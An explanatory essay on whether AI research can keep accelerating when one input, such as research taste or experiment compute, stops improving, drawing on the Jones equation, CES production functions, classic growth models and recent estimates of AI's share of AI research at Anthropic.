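# Whether compute-limited research can keep scaling when one of its factors stops improving

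## Background: research as a product of factors

Economists who study innovation often describe research as a production process that turns inputs, such as researchers' time and laboratory equipment, into new ideas. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence have borrowed this description because AI research is unusual in that its output, better AI software, can itself do some of the research. Many of their models multiply the inputs together, so that research effort equals, for instance, the quality of the ideas times the number of experiments. The models' predictions about what happens when one input stops growing depend heavily on the exact formula, which is in dispute.

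Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers improve every month, but its chips can never complete more than 1,000 experiments a month. Better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so the laboratory's monthly research output may keep rising. In that case, the fixed number of experiments affects only how much each improvement in the researchers adds to output. Alternatively, there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from 1,000 experiments, however well designed. Monthly output then approaches a maximum, and further improvement in the researchers adds almost nothing. Whether AI systems could improve their own software at an accelerating rate without more hardware depends partly on which case describes AI research.

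### What AI research uses and what it produces

The two main inputs to research are cognitive labour, the thinking and coding done by humans or AI systems, and research compute, the computing power available for experiments and for running AI researchers. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on the same kind of hardware as the experiments they design, so a laboratory with a fixed stock must split it between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, and experimental compute as separate inputs, since a shortage of either could hold research back.

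The output is a higher software level, S, which measures how much AI performance a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute, relative to today. At S = 2, a laboratory gets as much performance from its chips as it would from twice as many chips running today's software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research non-profit Forethought, counts nearly everything except the hardware as software: model architectures, training algorithms, methods of obtaining good data, prompting, and the "scaffolding" of tools and code around a model. Some software advances let a system do the same work with less compute, and others let it do work no earlier system could do. To put both on one scale, the report counts a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

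Measured progress has been fast, although the measures cover only part of this. Cunningham and colleagues track the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. However, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can hold depends on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Forethought put the doubling time for both kinds of efficiency at about six months, a rough midpoint between an estimate of eight months for training and one of about four months for running costs, which also includes some savings from hardware and market prices.

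Compute is a limiting input if extra labour achieves little until compute grows as well. It is often considered one in AI because researchers can judge few ideas about training without running experiments. A change to an architecture may look sound but do nothing, or help a small model but hurt a large one. Researchers usually find out by training models with and without the change and comparing them. If a laboratory doubles its researchers but not its chips, it has twice as many proposals and the same capacity to test them.

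The historical record doesn't show how much this matters, because labour and compute grew together. One rough estimate for language models, from the discussion under an essay by Greenblatt and Mallen, is that hardware grew about fourfold a year and effective labour about 1.6-fold, while algorithms improved three- to fourfold. If most of that algorithmic improvement came from labour, software progress could continue at a good pace on fixed hardware, but if it came from the growing hardware, progress would slow sharply once the laboratory stopped adding chips.

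### The software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with hardware held fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers then improve the software further. Greenblatt and Mallen call roughly the same thing a "software-only singularity". Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, and they keep "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

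Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the compute needed to train a leading AI system could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. It expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The number of copies can overstate how much work they would do. If an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

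A loop of this kind does not necessarily accelerate, because improvements get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which each AI system writes one research paper a month and progress is measured in papers. At first the chips can run one system, which takes two months to write the two papers that make the software efficient enough to run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, which Forethought calls a "fizzle".

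Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point the software level in the toy model is infinite. Physical limits would end this acceleration well before then. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The staff also doubles each time, so every doubling then takes equally long.

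Software progress that fizzles can still be fast for a while. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

In the toy model, AI systems alone produce papers. The model has no experiments to wait for and no second factor that could stop improving, so it can show how diminishing returns work against feedback but can't represent the laboratory with 1,000 experiments a month.

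### The Jones equation

The standard way to write down the same contest comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for research in general. With S for the software level and R for research effort, it reads:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the speed of progress, measured as the rise in the software level per unit of time. R is the combined input that drives this progress, and it may be a product of several factors. Some versions multiply the right side by a constant, which can be set to 1 by choosing suitable units.

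The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when a laboratory adds effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort gives less than twice the progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The estimate behind Greenblatt and Mallen's essay uses an exponent of 0.7, so doubling the workforce multiplies its effective labour by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

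The exponent β (beta) describes how fast progress gets harder as the software level rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S = S^(−β) × R^λ

At β = 0, steady effort improves software by a constant percentage each month indefinitely. At β = 0.5, the growth rate under steady effort has halved by the time software is four times as good as at the start. Some papers use φ (phi) for 1 − β. If φ is between 0 and 1, steady effort produces larger absolute gains each month as software improves, but smaller percentage gains. If φ is negative (β above 1), the absolute gains shrink too.

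To turn the equation into a model of a software intelligence explosion, one has to say how R depends on S. The research institute Epoch AI takes the simplest case in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*: AI systems do all the research, the stock of compute c is constant, and effort is just the efficiency of the AI systems times the compute that runs them, R = c × S. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

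(dS/dt) / S = c^λ × S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ > β and slows down if λ < β. Epoch AI writes the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β. The same rule holds in the toy model, with λ = 1. A threefold rise in the papers needed per doubling corresponds to a β of about 1.6, and a 1.5-fold rise to a β of about 0.6.

An ingredient that stops improving affects growth through research effort, R. Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. If effort rises in proportion to software, S, the exponent on S is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and each doubling of software makes growth about 15% faster. If the ingredient that stopped improving causes effort to rise only with the square root of S, the exponent is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and each doubling makes growth about 10% slower. Research effort still increases without limit, but there is no explosion. A ceiling on R would restrict growth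 even more.

The Jones equation does not determine which of these links is right. Epoch AI warns that R = c × S leaves out experiments, and that this simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does little to reduce the compute experiments need.

### Who disagrees

Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant once AI can automate AI research, but stresses that nobody can be confident either way. Epoch AI is more doubtful. Its estimates are consistent with returns high enough for an explosion, but hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, and Epoch AI suspects that new hardware helped researchers find the software improvements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models research effort as experiment throughput (the amount of experimentation completed per unit time) multiplied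 by research taste (the skill of getting more progress from each experiment). In such a model, better taste can still increase research effort when throughput stalls.

Academic economists joined the dispute more recently. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found that labour can readily replace compute under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all under another, in which progress requires experiments near the scale of the largest models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, concluded from a rough calculation that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

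### How much AI research AI already does

The best public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the ratings are based on the company's own records, including Slack messages.

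The non-profit evaluator METR measured the speed of progress, rather than a share of the work, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and interviews with staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that share very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can verify little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

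In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model put their own speed-up far higher, at around twelvefold. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, for example, that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the company's code.

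None of these figures comes from a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute may still have been growing at its usual pace.

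## Constant marginal product: limits on efficiency and caps on output

If the inputs to research simply multiply, there is a short, valid argument that research can keep scaling after one factor stops improving. But its premises are open to doubt. If some of them are false, research scales more slowly, and if others are false, it hits a ceiling.

### The argument

Suppose that research taste (T) has stopped improving, while experiment throughput (X) keeps growing. The argument then runs:

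1. Research effort is the product of taste and throughput, R = T × X.
2. T stays at its present level.
3. Each extra unit of X therefore adds the same amount, T, to research effort.
4. X can grow without limit.

So R can also grow without limit. In economics, the marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs fixed. Here, the marginal product of throughput is constant.

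Suppose a laboratory gets 3 units of progress from each experiment. A thousand experiments a month yield 3,000 units, and a million yield 3 million. If its researchers' taste had doubled in the meantime, the million experiments would have yielded 6 million. Output is therefore half what it could have been, but it can still grow without limit as the laboratory runs more experiments. Taste here is a limit on efficiency because it fixes how much each experiment yields. A stopped factor is a cap on output if it sets a maximum on the total, whatever the other inputs do.

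A limit on efficiency can still slow growth considerably. If taste and throughput each rose by 10% a month, research effort would rise by 21% a month. If taste stopped improving, research effort would rise by only 10% a month.

The same reasoning applies to the laboratory that can never complete more than 1,000 experiments a month, where throughput has stopped growing but taste can still improve. If R = T × X, each one-unit gain in taste adds 1,000 units of research effort, however good the researchers already are.

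No well-known work seems to make the argument in exactly this form, though its parts are common. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats better taste as more value per experiment. Saponati's blog post *what if we make research compute-bound?* (2026) likewise observes that two research systems can spend the same compute and gain very different amounts of understanding. That is a good reason to think of taste as a yield. However, the argument also needs the yield to stay the same when a laboratory runs a thousand times as many experiments, and comparing two systems at equal compute provides no evidence of that.

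### Whether the inputs multiply

The formula R = T × X can be a definition or a claim about the world. If T is total progress divided by the number of experiments, the formula is true by definition, but T need not stay constant as X grows. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments probably works further down its list of ideas, so average progress per experiment falls even if its researchers are as skilled as before.

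If T instead measures the researchers' skill, it can stay fixed while X grows, but the formula might then be false. Even skill may depend on throughput, since researchers develop taste partly by seeing how experiments turn out.

There is a reasonable case for modeling research output as skill multiplied by the number of experiments. A better method of choosing experiments can improve every experiment in the laboratory at no extra cost, whereas a second microscope helps only the people who use it. Doubling both skill and the number of experiments could therefore quadruple output. The product is also zero if either factor is zero, which fits the fact that research needs both.

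Research might not keep scaling, because one factor may be useful only with enough of the other. Suppose one senior researcher has to interpret every result, and she can make sense of 100 results a month. The laboratory gains from its first 100 experiments each month, but further results pile up unread. Her capacity therefore caps output, whereas in the formula R = T × X it would only determine how much the laboratory learned from each experiment.

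Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a similar example with time as the scarce factor. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and extra staff can't eliminate the time these steps take in sequence. Epoch AI adds that engineers with better tools might redesign the factory much faster, so this isn't necessarily a hard physical limit. The ceiling can therefore rise as tools improve.

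### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

A milder possibility is that research effort rises less than proportionally with throughput. If it follows R = T × X^0.65, for example, each further experiment adds less than the one before. The AI Futures Project uses 0.65 as its default exponent, but applies it to experiment compute rather than throughput.

Doubling X now multiplies R by about 1.6, and a hundredfold increase in X multiplies R by 20. The marginal product falls from 0.65T at X = 1 to about 0.005T at X = 1,000,000. R still has no ceiling, because it passes any level once X is large enough. Raising R a hundredfold takes about 1,200 times as many experiments, and raising it a thousandfold takes about 41,000 times as many.

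A constant marginal product is sufficient for unbounded output but not necessary. Total output is the sum of what each experiment adds, so if every experiment adds at least some fixed positive amount, however small, enough of them will take the total past any level.

If the additions from extra experiments shrink towards zero, whether total output has a ceiling depends on how fast they shrink. If the second experiment adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the hundredth a hundredth, the total grows without limit, though a million experiments yield only about 14 times as much as the first one alone. If the second instead adds a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth, and the hundredth a ten-thousandth, the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first experiment's contribution. The marginal product falls to zero in both cases, so knowing that extra experiments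 will become almost worthless isn't enough to infer that research has a ceiling.

### Where the extra experiments come from

The argument can also fail when every experiment yields as much as the last, because a laboratory may be unable to run more of them. Suppose it has a million chip-hours a month and each experiment takes 1,000. It can run at most 1,000 experiments a month. If each yields 3 units of progress, its research effort can't exceed 3,000 units a month. One more experiment would still add 3 units, but the laboratory has no chip-hours left to run it.

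More generally, if the laboratory has C units of compute a month and each experiment uses c units, then X cannot exceed C/c and R cannot exceed T × C/c. Compute therefore caps output as long as T, C and c are fixed. The cap rises if better software lowers c, or if researchers learn more from each experiment, which raises T.

Some AI researchers expect a shortage of this kind. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, so that cognitive labour grew 900-fold. Its main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. Five people's guesses about a situation far outside their experience are weak evidence for any particular ceiling, but they give a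 reason to doubt that a laboratory could run as many experiments as it liked once labour became abundant.

### The CES production function

Economists often use a single formula that covers both limits on efficiency and caps on output, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and K and L are two inputs. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, determines how much K counts relative to L. The parameter ρ (rho), which can't exceed 1, determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists also measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and as ρ falls, the scarcer input matters more.

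Below, K grows and L has stopped growing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) swaps the letters, using L for AI cognitive labour, which grows, and K for compute, which stays fixed. Output in that paper is the pace of software progress, so a cap on output limits how fast software can improve, not the level it can reach.

To see what happens as K grows, divide both sides by K:

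Y/K = [α + (1−α)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the average output per unit of K. Differentiating the original formula gives the marginal product of K, which depends on the same ratio:

Marginal product of K = α × (Y/K)^(1−ρ)

As K grows and L stays fixed, L/K shrinks towards zero. The sign of ρ determines what this does to output.

If ρ is between 0 and 1, the term (L/K)^ρ also shrinks to zero. The average and marginal products of K then both approach α^(1/ρ), a positive floor, so output has no ceiling. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 0.25. When L = 1, the marginal product is 0.5 at K = 1, about 0.33 at K = 10 and about 0.28 at K = 100. The stopped input still contributes to output, but production is possible without it, since each unit of K would yield 0.25 even with no L.

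At ρ = 0 the exponent 1/ρ has no value, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches a simpler one:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use widely. The marginal product of K is α × (L/K)^(1−α), which falls toward zero as K grows. Output still has no upper limit, because K^α eventually exceeds any level.

METR (2026) used this function, along with the more general CES, in a July note about AI and research output. The function's inputs are code and everything else researchers produce, and the exponent on code is the share of time spent coding. If researchers spend half their time coding, and AI multiplies the amount of code by 100 while the rest of their output stays the same, research output rises tenfold. If they spend only 30% of their time coding, it rises about fourfold.

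If ρ is below 0, K^ρ shrinks to zero as K grows, so the growing input drops out of the original formula. What remains is a ceiling:

Y < (1−α)^(1/ρ) × L

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, output can't exceed 2L, where L is the input that has stopped improving. Only an increase in L can raise this ceiling.

The table compares these cases with the simple product, for L = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Formula | Output at K = 1 | Output at K = 10 | Output at K = 100 | As K grows without limit |
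|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, Y = L × K | 1 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling; marginal product stays at 1 |
| CES, ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling; marginal product falls to 0.25 |
| CES, ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling; marginal product falls to 0 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | Ceiling of 2; marginal product falls to 0 |

Inputs replace each other no more easily in the product than in the Cobb-Douglas function, since both functions multiply their inputs. The product's output grows fastest because both of its exponents are 1, so doubling both inputs quadruples output. In Cobb-Douglas the exponents are α and 1−α, so doubling both inputs only doubles it.

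This puts R = T × X on the boundary of the capped cases. At α = 0.5, squaring the Cobb-Douglas output gives K × L. Squaring the output at ρ = −1 also makes output quadruple when both inputs double, but output is still capped, at 4 instead of 2. Someone who believes that taste and throughput strongly reinforce each other therefore still has to show that ρ isn't negative to rule out a cap.

### How high the ceiling is, and how hard it is to see

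A negative ρ can imply a ceiling close to today's output or one far above it. With α = 0.5 and both inputs set to 1 today, Forethought calculates a ceiling of 2 times today's output at ρ = −1, 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 times at ρ = −0.1. At ρ = −0.2, the growing input has to increase about 14,000-fold before output reaches half the ceiling.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on α, which Forethought sets at 0.5 throughout and calls less important for its purposes. At ρ = −0.2, a weight of 0.9 on the growing input raises the ceiling from 32 to 100,000, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to about 1.7. An estimate of ρ can therefore show whether a stopped factor caps output, but calculating the cap also requires an estimate of α.

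It is hard to tell which case applies from small changes in the inputs. If K doubles while L stays at 1, output rises to 1.43 at ρ = 0.2, to 1.41 at ρ = 0 and to 1.40 at ρ = −0.2. Distinguishing these would require very precise data, although output has a ceiling only in the last case. Forethought notes that estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Estimates also depend on the choice of inputs. The contrasting results of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* came from fitting two CES functions, with different measures of compute, to data from the same four AI laboratories.

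A fixed stock of compute can also cap output with respect to one input and limit efficiency with respect to another. The AI Futures Project uses a CES function with a negative ρ to combine coding labour and experiment compute into throughput, and then multiplies throughput by taste. If compute is fixed, adding coding labour cannot raise throughput above a certain ceiling. The forecasters therefore expect further progress in automating coding to matter less and less. But taste is outside the CES function, so in this model it can still raise research effort after throughput has levelled off.

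### Growth with a fixed factor

In the 1980s and 1990s, economists studied a similar question, whether an economy could keep growing by accumulating capital while labour or land stayed fixed. In the standard models it couldn't, because each additional machine added less output than the one before.

Suppose output is the square root of K, the stock of machines, as in the Cobb-Douglas row of the table, that 5% of the machines wear out each year, and that the economy turns all its output into new ones. At 400 machines, it builds 20 a year and 20 wear out, so the stock stops growing. Output would grow without limit if K did, but K stops at 400 because the economy has to build machines out of its own output. *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1990) shows more generally that if production follows a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns to scale and needs a fixed factor,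 the growth rate of capital must converge to zero even if nobody consumes anything.

Rebelo's remedy, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1991, was a model in which the marginal product of capital doesn't fall. Its simplest version is

Y = A × Z

Here Z combines physical capital with human capital, meaning people's skills, and A is a constant. Economists call this the AK model because capital is usually written K. If A is 0.15 and 5% of the capital wears out each year, an economy that reinvests everything grows by 10% a year indefinitely. The formula has the same form as R = T × X with taste fixed, where A corresponds to taste (T) and capital to throughput (X).

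The AK model leaves out fixed factors, but Rebelo shows that growth can continue with them present, depending on where the economy uses them. In a larger version of the model, producers need land to make consumption goods but not to make capital. Capital can then grow at a constant rate, and consumption grows at a proportional rate. If the exponent on capital in making consumption goods is 0.5, consumption grows about half as fast as capital. A country with more land has a higher level of consumption but the same growth rate, so land is a limit on efficiency. For growth to continue, the economy needs what Rebelo calls a "core" of capital goods that it can produce without using fixed factors directly or indirectly.

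Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, took a different approach and kept the fixed factor in the production of everything. They pointed out that diminishing returns require the marginal product of capital to fall, but not to fall to zero. With the amount of labour fixed, their production function with one kind of capital has the form

f(k) = bk + g(k)

where k is capital per worker. The part g(k) has ordinary diminishing returns, and its marginal product eventually vanishes. The marginal product of capital as a whole therefore falls towards b and stays above it.

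If b = 0.1 and g(k) is the square root of k, output with 1 unit of capital is 1.1, and about 91% of it comes from the square-root part. At 100 units, output is 20 and each part supplies half. At 10,000 units, output is 1,100 and the square-root part supplies only 9%. Over this range the marginal product of capital falls from 0.6 to 0.105, but it can't fall below 0.1. As capital grows, nearly all output comes from the part that needs no labour, and Jones and Manuelli find that capital's share of income approaches 100%. The CES function with ρ above 0 behaves the same way, except that its marginal product can't fall below α^(1/ρ).

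A positive floor guarantees that output has no ceiling as capital grows. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will accumulate the capital. Households save only if the return makes up for waiting, and machines wear out. Jones and Manuelli therefore require that

d × (b + 1 − δ) > 1

where d is the weight households give to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If d is 0.96 and δ is 0.05, b has to exceed about 0.092. At b = 0.1 the economy grows forever. At b = 0.05 it eventually stops, although the production function itself has no ceiling.

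The condition about a core is hard to satisfy for AI research on fixed hardware. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so it is hard to name an input that a laboratory could expand without using the fixed factor at all. Rebelo identifies increasing returns to scale as another way to sustain growth when a fixed factor is essential. Under increasing returns, doubling every input, including the fixed one, more than doubles output. The product R = T × X has this property, since doubling both factors quadruples research effort. Anyone who relies on the constant-marginal-product argument is therefore assuming much stronger returns to scale than the standard growth models do. This assumption is more plausible for research than for machines, because one good idea can improve every experiment.

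The comparison with capital is also imperfect because improved algorithms don't wear out as machines do. Wear is why the economy in the example stalled at 400 machines. A laboratory doesn't have to spend a growing share of its effort replacing old software gains, but it may find that each new gain takes more effort than the last. In the Jones equation, β measures this difficulty.

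## What "without bound" can mean

A ceiling on research effort isn't a ceiling on software. A laboratory whose research effort never rises again can still find improvements, and each one adds to those it already has. Someone who says that software could improve "without bound" may therefore mean any of three things:

1. The software level, S, has no maximum. Given enough time, it passes any level.
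2. The growth rate of S doesn't fall. Each doubling takes no longer than the one before.
3. The growth rate keeps rising, so fast that S becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. Mathematicians say that such a model diverges.

If S gains one unit every year, it has no maximum, but its growth rate falls from 100% in the first year to 50% in the second and 33% in the third. If S doubles every year, its growth rate is constant. In the accelerating version of Forethought's toy model, S diverges after eight months. Only divergence is an intelligence explosion, so showing that S has no maximum, or even that it grows exponentially, is not enough to show that an explosion will happen.

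The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has caused similar confusion. METR (2026) observes in a July note that some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no humans. A laboratory can have some feedback without faster-than-exponential growth.

### Constant research effort

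Suppose research effort, R, has reached a ceiling and stays there. With λ = 1, the Jones equation becomes

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Moving the S terms to the left and integrating from S = 1 at time zero gives, for β above 0,

(S^β − 1) / β = R × t

and therefore

S = (1 + β × R × t)^(1/β)

After a long time the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, and S rises in proportion to t^(1/β). It grows as the square of time at β = 0.5, linearly at β = 1 and as the square root of time at β = 2. S has no maximum in any of these cases, but its growth rate, R / (1 + β × R × t), falls towards zero. A cap on research effort therefore slows the growth of software without capping its level. If λ differs from 1, R^λ replaces R, which affects only the speed because R^λ is also constant.

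How reassuring this is depends on β. Suppose β = 1.2 and software initially grows at 100% a year. With constant effort, S reaches 10 after about 12 years, 100 after about 210 years and 1,000 after about 3,300 years. If the ceiling on effort were 32 times higher, and the laboratory worked at that ceiling from the start, it would reach each value of S in 1/32 of the time, so S = 100 would take six and a half years. At β = 5 and the original level of effort, even S = 10 would take 20,000 years, so the lack of a maximum would make no practical difference.

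When β is positive, exponential growth requires effort to keep rising. If λ = 1, β = 1.2 and effort grows by 12% a year, software eventually grows by 10% a year. In Jones's original account, a growing population supplied the extra effort. In an essay on the mathematics of explosive growth, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the same equation doesn't produce even exponential growth if the population is constant. In a laboratory with fixed chips and no new staff, only better software can increase effort.

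### Feedback from software to research effort

Let research effort rise as a power of the software level, R = S^n, with both equal to 1 today. The feedback exponent, n, is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in the software level. If one measures time so that the starting growth rate is 1, the growth rate of software becomes

(dS/dt) / S = S^(λn − β)

If λn is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and the model diverges. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λn is less than β, growth slows, but S still has no maximum. Epoch AI's condition, that λ/β must exceed 1, is the special case n = 1, where effort rises in proportion to software.

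The solution has the same form as before, with β − λn in place of β:

S = (1 + (β − λn) × t)^(1/(β − λn))

Feedback too weak to cause an explosion therefore has the same effect as a lower β, so progress still gets harder, but more slowly. When λn exceeds β, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(λn − β), and S becomes infinite.

A one-time increase in the number of chips multiplies the growth rate by a constant but leaves λn − β unchanged. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion using a "reproduction number" for research gains, which compares how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. If capability is measured by the logarithm of S, this number equals λn/β. Gains build on one another when it is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Burtsev warns that rapid progress is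 poor evidence of self-amplification, because a well-funded laboratory can advance quickly with a number below 1. Self-amplification can also be missed, because a laboratory with a number just above 1 may speed up very slowly.

### A worked example with two factors

When factors multiply, their exponents add. If research taste, T, rises as S^0.5 and experiment throughput, X, rises as S^1, their product rises as S^1.5. A factor that stops improving is constant, so its exponent is zero and it adds nothing to n.

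The table uses these two exponents with β = 1.2 and λ = 1. All the values are invented. The starting growth rate is 100% a year, compounded continuously, which would multiply software by about 2.7 each year if it stayed constant. The stock of chips is fixed, so throughput can rise only if better software lets each chip complete more experiments.

| What keeps improving | n | λn − β | S after 1 year | S after 3 years | S after 10 years | Growth rate after 10 years |
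|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and experiments per chip | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2,150 | Diverges after 3.3 years | None |
| Experiments per chip; taste has stopped | 1 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 243 | 33% |
| Taste; experiments per chip have stopped | 0.5 | −0.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 19.5 | 12.5% |
| Neither | 0 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 7.7% |

If either factor stops improving, the explosion doesn't happen, but software has no maximum whether neither, one or both stop. How much a stop slows software progress depends on the exponent it removes, so progress slows more here when experiments per chip stop improving than when taste does. After one year the four cases are still fairly close, so an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell which one describes the laboratory.

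An explosion is still possible when one factor stops improving. If β were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the model would diverge after about 1.4 years with both factors growing and after 5 years with taste stopped, because experiments per chip would provide enough feedback on their own. If experiments per chip stopped improving instead, λn would be only 0.5, and growth would slow.

It also matters when taste stops improving. Suppose that in the original example it improves for two years and then stops. By that time S is about 21 and growing at 250% a year. The growth rate starts to fall at once, but from a much higher level, so after ten years S is about 66,000 instead of 243.

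In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), experiment compute is the factor that stops growing. Research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of cognitive labour and experiment compute, with an exponent of 0.5 on each in the median case. Labour rises in proportion to software and compute stays fixed, so n = 0.5. With Forethought's λ of 0.6 and β of 0.25, λn is 0.3, which is slightly above β, so progress accelerates and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. If experiment compute also grew in proportion to software, n would be 1 and each doubling would take about 22% less time. Forethought describes these inputs as rough guesses, and with compute fixed, a slightly higher β would make each doubling take longer than the last.

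All these calculations assume constant exponents. That assumption is appropriate when the stopped factor limits efficiency, but if the stopped factor caps output, n shrinks over time. In the CES function with ρ = −1 and equal weights, a 1% rise in the growing input raises output by 0.5% when the two inputs are equal, by about 0.09% when the growing input is ten times the stopped one, and by about 0.01% when it is a hundred times as large. If taste and throughput combined in this way and taste stopped improving, the feedback through experiments would eventually disappear too, and software would end up on the constant-effort path.

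### Factors in a product and links in a loop

Where a stop occurs also affects whether it removes one term from n or all of them. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a network of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the products for separate loops.

Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how easily researchers find the next improvement, with an elasticity of 1 − β in the Jones equation. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster, with an elasticity of λn. Progress accelerates if the two elasticities sum to more than 1, which is the same as λn exceeding β.

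In this model n is itself a product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 2%, and that a 1% rise in capabilities raises research effort by 0.75%. Then n = 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, the same value as in the table's first row. If capabilities stopped responding to better algorithms, n would be 0 × 0.75 = 0. Taste and experiments per chip, by contrast, are parallel routes from software to research effort, so if one stopped responding to better software, research effort would still rise through the other.

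Burtsev's model contains a link of this kind, which he calls operational closure. It is the fraction of a potential research gain that survives evaluation, integration and deployment to reach the next generation of AI systems. If a laboratory's better models never reach the AI agents that do its research, closure is zero and the loop ends, even if those models would have given the agents better research taste and let them run experiments more efficiently. Human involvement doesn't necessarily lower closure, provided people can check and integrate the work efficiently.

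A link can also weaken gradually. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. This has the same form as the CES function with ρ = −1, so A responds less and less as A₂ improves. The result is a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. A low natural ceiling has a similar effect. If the code that runs a chip's calculations already achieves half of the chip's possible performance, it can improve only twofold.

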